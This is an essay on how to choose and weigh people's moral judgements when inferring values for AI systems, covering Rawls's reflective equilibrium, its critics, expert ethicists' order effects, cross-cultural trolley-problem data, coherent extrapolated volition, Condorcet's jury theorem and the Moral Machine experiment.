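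For example, several people might claim a share of a limited stock of food, and the judges might regularly favour the hungriest. One of Rawls's own principles ranks claims by their strength, which depends on the need that the good ordinarily satisfies. Hunger therefore strengthens a claim to food, while the number of letters in a person's surname is irrelevant. Someone who had never seen the judges' verdicts could apply this principle and rank the claims as they did. To show that an explication is unsatisfactory, a critic has to produce a considered judgement that the principles contradict or leave undecided.

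Rawls asks for general principles, as few as possible, in words that an average competent person can understand. A separate principle for every case would reproduce the verdicts but add nothing to a list of them. Each judgement consists of the facts, the competing interests and a verdict on which interest should have priority, with no reasons given.

For Rawls, an explication gives principles that would lead someone who adopted them to make the same judgements. It is not an account of what moral words mean or what people intend to assert with them, so one can look for it without deciding between realism and expressivism. Nor is it a theory of what caused the judgements. The principles are a possible cause, but the actual cause might be the perception of a moral property, or an emotion that comes from the judge's upbringing. Rawls finds such questions interesting but irrelevant to his method,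 since he thinks objectivity depends on having a reasonable procedure. On this view, Greene and colleagues' brain scans could neither support nor undermine an explication.

Rawls dismisses only the causes of the judgements that remain after his conditions have removed those that come from fear, self-interest or ignorance. But a prejudice shared by all the competent judges of a period could remain too, since they would feel certain of it and agree about it, and they might have nothing personal to gain. To find such a prejudice, one might well have to ask where the judgement came from.

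### From matching principles to justified ones

Rawls calls the search for an explication an empirical inquiry, so he needs a further premise to justify the principles it finds. His premise is that considered judgements are more likely than any others to represent the mature convictions of competent people. If that is right, we have some reason to accept a principle that matches them. He adds that individual peculiarities will tend to cancel out over many judges and many cases. This is plausible only for errors that differ from person to person, since errors that everyone makes would not cancel.

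So far the judgements serve only as data. But Rawls also asks whether competent judges come to accept the principle after discussing it freely and comparing it with their own judgements. He also asks whether it can settle questions that used to perplex them, such as the justification of punishment, much as a good scientific theory predicts facts that nobody knew.

His last test is whether the principle can sometimes lead people to give up a judgement that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame others for character traits that those others would have had whatever they chose. When somebody points out that this conflicts with the rule against blaming people for what they could not have changed by choosing, many decide that the rule is right and their judgement was wrong. Rawls would like to find a reason for the original mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, but he doesn't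 require one.

Rawls offers seven principles and uses the Inquisition to try out two of them. The inquisitors argued that heretics interfered with other people's interest in salvation by causing them to be damned. One of Rawls's principles forbids denying a claim for the sake of another unless there is good evidence that the two will conflict. There was no such evidence, so the Inquisition acted unjustly. Rawls then imagines an institution that punishes people for believing anything without evidence. This is also unjust, because another principle sets a presumption in favour of every claim unless it interferes with someone else's, and an unproven belief need not affect anyone else. Scientists often work on unproven hypotheses, and religious believers often admit that they cannot prove their faith.

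The example concerns a question that moralists and jurists had settled long before, so it shows only that the principles can handle an easy case. Rawls also relies on his own sense of what thoughtful people think, and never assembled a panel of judges or collected their verdicts. He admits that nobody yet knows whether a comprehensive explication exists. He argues that the variety of moral codes doesn't rule one out, because codes may vary even if the considered judgements of competent people have something in common. The only way to find out is to propose principles and test them. If someone objects that a principle could pass every test and still not be justified, Rawls suspects them of asking for a kind of proof that even the rules of inductive logic don't have.

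### Reflective equilibrium

*Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* describes a change in Rawls's thinking after 1951, from a strong emphasis on foundations to an emphasis on coherence, in which beliefs support one another. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls drops the panel of judges and writes that only the views of the author and the reader count. A considered judgement is now one made by somebody with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well. In 1951 these judgements had all been about particular cases, but Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes a later remark by Rawls that people have them at every level of generality, from particular cases up to first principles.

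Dworkin (1973) describes how the new method works in *The Original Position*. A person starts with convictions she holds more or less firmly. Most people, for example, are surer that a state must not execute its own innocent citizens than that it must not kill innocent foreign civilians in war. She looks for principles that support these convictions and give guidance where she is unsure. If no acceptable set of principles supports them all, she adjusts both her principles and her convictions. She may accept a principle she disliked at first, or give up a conviction, usually one of the weaker ones. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree. Rawls calls even her firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", which she may have to revise.

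In 1951 Rawls allowed a principle to overrule a judgement, but only as the last of four tests. In his later procedure, we can revise either the principle or the judgement at any stage. According to Dworkin, a principle must also appeal to us in its own right. If we discovered that our ordinary moral judgements all served to keep one class in power, the principle "keep that class in power" would match them perfectly, but nobody would adopt it for that reason. We would trust the judgements less, unless a more respectable principle also fitted them. Evidence that our judgements serve the people in power can therefore count against those judgements, though it would not have counted against an explication.

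The equilibrium can be narrow or wide. In a narrow one, a person finds principles that fit her existing judgements, apart from a few small corrections. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes what a speaker already knows how to do. To reach a wide one, she has to consider every principle she might plausibly accept and the arguments for and against it, and she may change her mind completely. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and his book compares only a few theories. For someone trying to infer Ana's values, a narrow equilibrium would give a tidied version of what she thinks now, while a wide one would give what she might think after an enormous amount of philosophy, which she might not recognise as her own view.

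The philosopher Norman Daniels gave wide equilibrium its best-known form in a 1979 article, which Weissbord examines closely in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*. Daniels seeks agreement among a person's considered judgements, her moral principles and her background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what morality does for a society. The theories must favour the principles on grounds partly independent of the judgements the principles were meant to fit.

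Knight gives an example of how this can fail. Someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off adopts this as a principle. He claims further support from the theories that nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But if he believes the theory about responsibility only because of his original conviction, he has counted that conviction twice.

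Weissbord doubts that background theories solve the problem, because they rest partly on considered judgements of their own. If we trust the theories because of those judgements, we have to ask why we should trust the judgements. If we trust them because they lead to principles we like, we have only shown that our views fit together. Daniels suggests that people may agree about background theories because the theories are roughly true. But people could also agree because they had similar upbringings.

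It is also somewhat unclear what an equilibrium is supposed to establish. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* argues that Daniels's account is deliberately non-psychological, whereas Rawls's own was partly psychological. A person's judgements need only be data if the aim is to describe her sense of justice, but they have to provide some support as premises if the aim is to justify principles to her.

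### The charge of systematised prejudice

Peter Singer, R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt thought that Rawls had given people's existing judgements too much weight. Weissbord quotes Singer's 1974 article on Rawls and the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in which Singer asks why such judgements should be a test of anything. Singer says we might equally well assume that they come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs a group once needed to survive. He adds that if two societies start from different judgements, a different theory could be "valid" for each without either society being wrong. In another passage, quoted in *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, Singer appeals to the is–ought gap and fears that philosophers who forget it can only defend the status quo.

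Hare thought that a theory one can check against people's actual moral judgements is an anthropological theory about what people think they ought to do. He mocked the "cosy unanimity" of Rawls and his readers. In his view, people starting an argument need to agree only about logic, the facts and the interests of those involved, and moral agreement should come at the end.

Brandt objected that a firm conviction may be no better than a fiction, and he asked why a coherent set of fictions should be better than any other. He wanted us to step outside our own moral tradition and ask which parts of it we can still justify. He thought the search for equilibrium might be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". He also complained that the method gives no particular way to settle a conflict between a general conviction and a specific one. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart,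 Betz and Brun (2021) found that hardly anyone had tried to formalise the method, and they built a formal model of it.

O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends Rawls by pointing out that he relies on judgements that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such. O'Neil also argues that every justification has to appeal to moral agreement at some point. This has some force against Hare, because agreement about facts and logic may not be enough to settle what people should do. It does little to answer Singer, since people who agree may have inherited their judgements from the same discarded religion.

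Knight reports a better reply from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who says that justification comes from the process of revising judgements, not from the initial judgements. If two people reach different equilibria, they can trace where they diverged and ask who made the better decision. Neither has to conclude that the other's principles are justified. Knight adds that people can consider a critic's suspicions as part of this process. For example, someone who becomes convinced that her judgement about sex is a relic of an abandoned religion can drop it for that reason.

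This works for prejudices that a person can learn to recognise. Knight concedes that an unshakeable commitment to random killing might still survive in someone's equilibrium. He compares this person to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions. But a creationist's colleagues can show him fossils, whereas a critic of the random killer can offer mainly more moral judgements, which the killer may not share.

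Singer also complains that if wide equilibrium takes in every relevant argument, including the arguments against it, there seems to be no other method that anyone could use. Schmidt disputes this in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*. Scanlon accepts much of the charge, but he observes that the method still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified before the process starts, or leaving a class of considered judgements out of it. Knight notes that two critics of reflective equilibrium, Brandt and Hare, both proposed ways of justifying moral views without it.

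### Judgements that fit no principle

Dworkin imagines an official who thinks it unjust to punish an attempted murder as severely as a successful one, but who also thinks that a person's guilt depends only on what he intended. A gunman who misses may have intended exactly what a gunman who hits did, and the official can find no set of principles that fits both convictions. What he should do next depends on what kind of thing he thinks his convictions are.

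Dworkin's "natural" model treats moral judgements as observations of a moral reality that exists whether or not anyone notices it. The philosopher works out principles from them as a naturalist works out the shape of an animal from its bones. On this model, the official should keep the troublesome conviction and continue to act on it, just as an astronomer keeps a clear observation that no theory can yet explain. The official trusts that some principle reconciles his convictions, even if nobody ever finds it.

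The "constructive" model treats the convictions as commitments that have to be made coherent. The philosopher is like a sculptor who carves the animal that best fits a pile of bones, without supposing that such an animal ever lived. Dworkin compares this to a judge who hears a claim to a new legal right and looks for a principle that would justify both the earlier decisions and the new one. On this model, an official who can't reconcile his convictions has to give one up now, even if he hopes to find better principles later. Dworkin argues that officials should act on a public theory so that others can predict and challenge what they do. An appeal to a special intuition might conceal prejudice or self-interest.

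Dworkin argues that reflective equilibrium makes sense only on the constructive model. Suppose utilitarianism fits all of someone's convictions except her conviction that slavery would be wrong even if it increased welfare. The method may permit her to discard that conviction to make the theory fit. If the conviction were an observation, this would be like a naturalist erasing inconvenient footprints. Scientists reject some observations, but they owe an explanation for doing so. The laws of optics, for example, explain why a traveller sees water in the desert where there is only sand. Rawls's remark in 1951 that such an explanation is desirable but not essential supports Dworkin's reading.

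A defender of the natural model could reply that all observers make mistakes, and that a judgement is more likely to be mistaken if it conflicts with many others. How much more likely depends on the error rate for judgements of that kind. Dworkin answers that he cannot regard his own conviction as false while it seems to him as sound as the rest. Other people's disagreement may lead him to reconsider a conviction, but it gives him no reason to abandon it if it still seems sound. That seems too strict, because people often accept that their memory of an event must be wrong when it conflicts with everyone else's, even if it remains vivid.

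Weissbord objects that the constructive model requires only that people hold their convictions sincerely, and sincerity doesn't show that convictions are true. Dworkin doesn't claim that it does. He wants consistency because he thinks it unfair for officials to act without a public theory, which is a moral premise. But an official could sincerely hold racist convictions, make them coherent and publish the result. People would then know what to expect from him and could argue with him about it, but he would still treat them unjustly.

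The two models also have different consequences for combining many people's judgements. On the constructive model, a community can build its programme from the convictions that all its members share, or from every conviction that any of them holds. On the natural model, each member will think that the combined set includes false observations or leaves out true ones. If Ana regards her verdict on the footbridge as an observation, and her neighbours leave it out because they disagree, she has no reason to believe that their principles are right.

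## Choosing whose judgements count

Rawls chose his competent judges for their ability to find out what is just, so he excluded anyone who stood to gain or lose by the verdict. This rule excludes the man who would be pushed in the footbridge case, because his life is at stake, even though he has the strongest claim to a say in whether he is pushed.

"Whose judgements count?" can mean whose judgements are good evidence, either of what is right or of what people value, or who is entitled to a say. The answers can differ, because a personal stake makes someone's judgement less reliable as evidence but often entitles them to a vote. Suppose a town has to decide whether to let a landlord evict his tenants and build a hotel. A retired judge in another country might be an excellent person to ask whether the eviction would be fair, but she has no claim to take part in the decision. The tenants do,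 because they could lose their homes, even if that fear makes it hard for them to think clearly.

Some beings have a claim on us but make no moral judgements. Babies are the clearest example, and many people would add animals and future generations. If we infer values only from judgements, we will ignore these beings unless the people we consult speak up for them.

### Principles for people who disagree

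Gabriel's case for fair principles is mainly about whether anyone is entitled to impose a moral theory on others. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth, since each of the main ones either has implications that are very hard to accept or leaves too much open. But he thinks that even finding the true theory would not be enough, because reasonable people disagree about how to live, and whoever found it probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful AI system would then mean imposing it on people who reject it, which he fears could lead to domination.

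He considers three ways to avoid this. Designers could look for principles that people already accept for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights protect people's welfare. Designers could also ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society, which is Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Or people could discuss the principles and vote on them.

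Gabriel mentions two defences of voting. One is that groups that vote often make better decisions. If that were the only reason to vote, a town should stop holding votes as soon as it found a panel of experts with a better record. The other defence is that people are equals and should live under rules they helped make. On this view, a bad result doesn't show that anyone should have been denied a vote.

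Deciding who is entitled to a say doesn't settle everything, though. Gabriel describes a review of 84 documents on the ethics of AI, which found wide support for principles such as transparency and fairness. He asks whether the people behind the documents meant the same thing by "fairness", which is a question about evidence. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. Even a perfectly fair vote could endorse such injustices.

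### Professional ethicists

If the aim is to find out what is right, professional ethicists are an obvious group to ask. They know the arguments, and some have spent years on cases like the footbridge. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts. They believe that ethicists agree about many particular cases, especially about how machines should treat people, and that a machine shouldn't make decisions that ethicists really disagree about.

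One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. An ethicist rates each option by how far it satisfies or violates duties such as staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. If the driver is weaving in and out of her lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving her alone scores −1 and +1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the program subtracts the second set of scores from the first and records +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy. In another case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The ethicist prefers leaving her alone, which differs from taking control only by +2 for autonomy.

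The program starts with a principle so permissive that it approves every option over every other. It then raises the minimum scores until the principle no longer approves any option that the ethicist rejected. If this also shuts out an option the ethicist preferred, the program adds an alternative clause to let it back in. After these two cases, the principle prefers one option to another if either of the following holds:

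- it does better on staying in lane by at least 1;
- it does worse by no more than 1 on staying in lane, and by no more than 1 on autonomy.

After six cases, the principle had five clauses. One of them ranks any option that keeps the car better in its lane above the alternative, whatever else happens. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the system could hold the car straight. Under that clause, taking control is better, but under another clause, about preventing imminent harm, leaving her alone is better, so the principle ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and adding this one would force a repair. The ethicist may have judged all six cases correctly, but six were too few.

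Anderson and Anderson tested the program's principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions from four areas. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time, but the other four agreed with it in 95 of their 112 answers, about 85%. This is good evidence that the program's answers reflect what such ethicists think, but it can't show that the ethicists are right.

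Kim and colleagues argue that to check whether experts' intuitions match valid principles more often than other people's do, we would have to identify those principles without the experts' help. If we could do that, they say, we might as well use the principles from the start. They also consider whether ethicists perceive right and wrong directly, as Ross believed, but they find this mysterious and point out that thoughtful experts often disagree.

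Their conclusion is a little hasty. A patient can check that a doctor was right about several past illnesses without being able to diagnose the next one. Similarly, an engineer might know enough about ethics to test ethicists on easy cases and then rely on them for harder ones. The engineer could also catch some errors without using any principles, by looking for verdicts that change when nothing relevant has changed.

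### Order effects in philosophers

The order in which someone hears two cases does not affect whether either act is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, varied the order of several pairs of cases and found that philosophers' verdicts shifted about as much as those of two comparison groups. Philosophers' support for general principles also shifted, including their support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw it second.

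Perhaps the philosophers had answered carelessly, or the specialists among them were more consistent than the rest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested both possibilities in a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case involved either pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to different versions of the case.

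Order affected ratings of the switch case the most. On average, participants gave it 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases. Among those who also saw the pushing case, 24% rated the two acts as equally bad when the switch case came first, and 45% did when it came second. Philosophers' ratings were no more stable than those of the other academics. The researchers also found no sign that the order effect was smaller among people who had to reflect, or among philosophers who said that they already had a stable opinion. Of the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% of the remaining philosophers. The difference between these two groups could be chance, but the results give no evidence that ethicists were less affected by order.

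Wording affected philosophers' choices as well. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, and 32% when it described them as lives saved.

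The evidence about principles is weaker. In the larger study, the order of the cases made almost no difference to philosophers' support for double effect, which was 59% in one order and 62% in the other. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post on the earlier experiment, suggests that philosophers' skill may lie in choosing principles that rationalise judgements they have already made. The double effect result does not support this suggestion, but another result from the larger study gives it some support. Philosophers' opinions about a different principle, on harming people face to face, depended on whether they had seen the pushing case or the trapdoor case.

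An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who has thought about pushing a man to his death may then notice for the first time that throwing the switch also kills a man who never agreed to die. But people who saw the switch case first had also seen both cases by the end, and they gave equal ratings much less often. Unless many of them would have gone back and changed their first answer, the order itself seems to have affected their judgements.

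These are averages, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman don't expect Thomson to change her mind if she heard the cases in a different order. Still, other researchers have confirmed the effect in philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. This counts against the "expertise defence", the argument that training protects philosophers from biases found in the general public. Ethicists may well be better than other people at producing arguments, which are useful to someone who doesn't trust their verdicts because she can check the arguments herself.

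Fedyk (2009), in *Philosophical Intuitions*, defends experts in another way. He says an intuition can be evidence of how a person represents something, or of whether the thing is really there. For the second purpose, he argues, an intuition's value depends on how accurate the person's concept is, not on how many people share the intuition. A modern physicist's concept of gravity, for example, is more accurate than a Newtonian's. Fedyk concludes that we should defer to experts about technical concepts and about many of the concepts that interest philosophers.

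The comparison with physics is of limited help, because experiments showed that the newer concept of gravity was better, and nobody has a comparable experiment for "wrong". But Fedyk's distinction does explain when a survey of the public is the right tool. If an engineer wants to know how people in general think about wrongness, or what they care about, an ethicist's better concept of wrongness is irrelevant.

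### Populations and cultures

Awad and colleagues also gave their participants, at least 200 in each of the 42 countries, a "loop" case, in which someone can divert the trolley onto another track where one worker's body will stop it. This uses the man's body as the footbridge case does, but nobody has to touch him, as in the switch case. On average across countries, 72% chose to sacrifice the worker, compared with 81% for the switch and 51% for the footbridge.

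The order of the three dilemmas was the same in every country, but the levels of support for sacrificing someone differed. The gap between the switch and the loop was small and fairly constant, while the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied much more, which suggests that culture strongly influences the footbridge verdict. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice someone than people in China or Japan. That contrast exaggerates the difference between East and West, though, because the United States was near the top of the Western countries and China and Japan were near the bottom of the Eastern ones. The volunteers were also mostly young and mostly male, so these may be differences between fairly similar groups within very different populations.

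Philosophers disagree about what such variation means. *Culturally Variant Intuitions*, a blog post about a conference session, reports that the philosopher Jason Stanley welcomed it. He thought cultural differences give philosophers a wider set of data to explain, and don't refute the practice of starting from intuitions about cases. A reader of the post objected that it is hard to see how a theory of rightness could treat a claim and its denial as equally valid starting points.

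The objection holds if the judgements are used as premises, but Stanley's proposal makes sense if the data are facts about what people judge. If most people in one country condemn pushing and most people in another don't, a theory of moral psychology should explain both facts. But a theory of what is right implies that at least one group is mistaken, unless it makes rightness depend on culture, and Stanley's wider data set doesn't show which group is mistaken.

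In *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way*, Muehlhauser treats variation in intuitions as a problem. He argues that philosophers appeal to their intuitions because they expect others to share them, and that experiments show this expectation to be false. In one study of the trolley problem, men were less likely than women to approve of throwing the switch when it would kill a stranger, but more likely to approve when it would kill a 12-year-old boy.

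Muehlhauser's best-known example is about knowledge rather than morality. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. This is a "Gettier case", in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Only 26% of Westerners said that Bob knows Jill drives an American car, compared with 56% of East Asians. But at the conference where Stanley spoke, Machery presented work in progress suggesting that people in different cultures react to Gettier cases much more similarly than earlier studies had found. Some reported differences may therefore disappear when researchers look again, which is a reason not to discard intuitions because of a single survey.

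Readers of Muehlhauser's essay offered two other replies. The first was that a word like "knows" is vague, so the participants may have been answering different questions. This is less of a worry for trolley cases that ask what to do. The second was that philosophers' evidence is the claim itself, so a person who sees that pushing is wrong has evidence that other people lack, however many they are. That may be true, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between two groups that are each convinced they have seen the truth.

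If these questions have right answers, Awad and colleagues' figures show the minimum share of participants who got them wrong. In the average country, about half got the footbridge case wrong, whichever answer is right, and at least 19% got the switch case wrong.

### Everyone, idealised

People disagree partly because they don't know enough or haven't thought for long enough, so one might ask what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed a version of this in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If he knew where it was, he would ask for box B.

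A person's extrapolated volition is, roughly, what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI system should predict this for all of humanity, taking into account how people would develop together. The system would then act where the predicted wishes agree. He also wanted it to require less agreement to refrain from an action than to take one.

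Everyone gets a say under Yudkowsky's proposal, and he hoped this would give people less reason to fight over who writes the program. The system acts on what people would think after correcting their mistakes, so nobody's present opinion is final. This resembles a wide reflective equilibrium that a machine works out on people's behalf.

It is doubtful that knowledge and clear thinking would make people's values converge. Hume thought a person could be fully informed and rational about means while having any aims at all, including cruel ones. Some people wish they were more ruthless, so the requirement that people become more like who they wish they were may make matters worse.

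If 15 seconds of reflection doesn't stop philosophers from being swayed by which case they saw first, the result of a million years of simulated reflection might also depend on which arguments came first. A quick questionnaire is weak evidence about such a long process, and Yudkowsky allowed for the problem by designing the system not to act when its predictions are too uncertain. But a system that doesn't act whenever the outcome depends on the starting point might hardly ever act. And if it did act, people would struggle to tell a correct prediction about their better selves from an error in the program.

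### Fanatics, sadists and past societies

Designers may be tempted to leave some people out, such as a fanatic who treats doubt as treason. We can say that his judgements are poor evidence about right and wrong without knowing whether his beliefs are true, because he has cut himself off from anything that might correct them. Idealisation, or working out what he would judge if he were more open-minded, may not help either, because he doesn't want to be more open-minded and might regard that version of himself as an apostate.

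A sadist, by contrast, may know that torture is wrong and enjoy it anyway. His moral judgements could be as accurate as anybody's, so there is no obvious reason to ignore them as evidence of what is right. But serving what he values would be dangerous. If he endorses his cruelty after reflection, giving him more information may only make him better at being cruel.

Neither case implies that the person loses his claim to a say. A fanatic has as much interest as his neighbours in clean water and a fair trial. It is often enough to disregard a particular wish, such as the wish to see other people suffer, and still count the rest of what he wants. This is also safer than excluding people, because those who draw up the list of fanatics may be fanatics themselves, as happened with the Inquisition.

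The dead outnumber the living, and many of them lived in societies that accepted slavery. If their judgements counted equally with ours, they might outvote us. If we excluded them because they were wrong about slavery, we would be using our own judgement as a premise to decide whose judgements are evidence. A better reason to distrust their verdict is that slaveholders profited from slavery and enslaved people could rarely speak against it in public. Even a defender of slavery would have to take these concerns seriously. They also apply to our own judgements wherever we profit from a practice and never hear from its victims.

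### What a majority is worth

So far it has seemed natural to look for the most reliable judges. Suppose that 101 people judge whether pushing is wrong, that there is a right answer, and that each of them independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of

C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k),

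where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. It comes to about 98%.

A large crowd can beat a panel of experts. If five ethicists each have a 75% chance of being right, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but the majority of 101 less reliable members of the public can do better. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this pattern, which is one reason to think that votes can be evidence.

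The reverse also holds. If each of the 101 people has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Asking more people makes this worse, and with 1,001 people the majority would be right less than 0.1% of the time. A modest bias that most people share, perhaps because they profit from an unjust practice, is enough to push their individual chances of being right below 50%.

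The calculation also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose that the 101 people belong to five congregations of about equal size, and that each person repeats what their minister says. If each minister independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 68% of the time. Treating the 101 judgements as separate pieces of evidence would then greatly overstate how much evidence there is.

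To use any of this, we need to know whether people are right more often than not, and we can't learn that from their votes alone. Suppose 61 people say that pushing is wrong and 40 say that it isn't. This result is equally likely whether pushing is wrong and each person is 60% reliable, or pushing is permissible and each person is 40% reliable. Asking the same people thousands of other questions doesn't help, because all their answers could be ambiguous in the same way. We need other evidence of whether they tend to be right, but the right answers are themselves in dispute.

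### Estimating reliability without an answer key

One way to avoid this problem is to look for general marks of good inquiry, as Rawls did with his competent judges. A commenter on *Culturally Variant Intuitions* suggests trusting a society's moral feelings more if it has a tradition of free and open discussion, and less if its practices are bad. Free discussion is a fairly neutral mark, since it also helps people find mistakes in physics and history, but judging a society by its practices requires us to know already which practices are bad.

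Even neutral marks of a good judge can fail to predict reliability. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers to simple maths problems. Moral judges seem to need this skill, yet philosophers were as vulnerable to order effects as anyone else. It seems wise to treat such marks as a reason to expect reliability, and then to test for it where possible.

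One way to test people's track records is to look at moral questions that people once disputed and have since more or less settled, and ask who got them right early. In 1776, for example, Quakers in Philadelphia barred their members from owning slaves. This test takes some of our present judgements as premises, but only those we are surest of, and we use them to decide whom to trust about the rest.

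There are so few such questions that someone could do well on them by luck. Someone who answered ten of them by tossing a coin would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so if a thousand historical figures had all guessed, about 55 of them would look like sages. To guard against this, one would have to choose the sages using some of the questions and test them on others. A good record on slavery might also be very weak evidence of good judgement about the footbridge case, where nobody profits and the difficulty is of another kind.

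Agreement between separate groups is a third source of evidence. If people with different histories reach the same verdict, one possible explanation is that the verdict is true. The ranking of the three trolley cases, which was the same in 42 countries, seems a good candidate for this explanation. But Awad and colleagues suggest that basic cognitive processes could explain the ranking, and if people everywhere share those processes, they would agree whether or not the ranking was correct.

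The groups need to differ in whatever might be leading them astray, not just live far apart. Close neighbours sometimes differ more in this respect than distant nations do. For example, if a landlord and his tenants both judge that an eviction would be unfair, self-interest can't explain both judgements.

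## Collecting judgements that can be used

Someone who has decided whose judgements count still has to decide what to ask and how. They could ask Ana whether pushing the man off the footbridge would be wrong, or whether it is ever right to kill one person to save several. They could have her press one of two buttons or answer in her own words, and give her five seconds or a week to respond. Each choice affects what her answer can be evidence of.

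### Cases or principles

One principle covers many cases, so asking people for principles could save effort, but people readily agree to principles that hardly commit them to anything. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives examples from a project in which members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The statements that emerged as shared values included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". People can vote for the first whatever they think is right, so their votes reveal almost nothing about what they value.

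It is harder to agree to a verdict on a particular case without meaning anything by it, but the verdict doesn't show which features of the case mattered. Researchers can find out by asking about many cases that differ in known ways. If Ana's answers depend on how many people will die but never on how old they are, then numbers matter to her and age apparently doesn't, even if she has never thought of a principle about either. The Moral Machine website used this method on a very large scale.

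### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million participants. In each dilemma, a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. Visitors to the website choose what the car should do by clicking on one of two pictures. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

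Visitors see 13 dilemmas in a session, one of which is completely random. The other 12 are split evenly among six contrasts: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The program also randomly varies who will die if the car does nothing, whether a group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. These features balance out over millions of answers, so the researchers can estimate the effect of age, for example, separately from the rest.

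For each contrast, the researchers calculated how much more likely participants were to spare one kind of character than the other. The difference for age was 0.49, so participants spared the younger characters roughly three times out of four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. Participants also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Almost half a million participants completed a survey about themselves. When the researchers divided them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, both groups favoured the same kind of character in every contrast.

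Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by how similar their results were. This produced a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere. Participants in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

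The participants were volunteers, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues find it reassuring that their clusters resemble established maps of world cultures, and that countries culturally further from the United States gave answers further from the American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that the answers aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that the Indonesians who visited the website answered as a typical Indonesian would.

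In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving said that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who follow the commission should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children to save adults. To give this warning, they need to know only what people think, and they don't claim that the public is right and the commission wrong.

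### What two buttons leave out

A visitor who agrees with the German commission has no way to say so. The best she can do is ignore age, perhaps by always letting the car stay on course, which brings the average effect of age closer to zero. But the average doesn't show how many people like her there are. A difference of about 0.5 would appear if everyone spared the young three times out of four, but also if half the participants always spared the young and the other half ignored age. In the second case, half the participants might accept the commission's rule.

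One session contains only two dilemmas about age, which is too few to tell these groups apart. Someone who ignores age would still spare the younger characters both times in a quarter of sessions. We can therefore learn a great deal about a population from the data, but very little about Ana.

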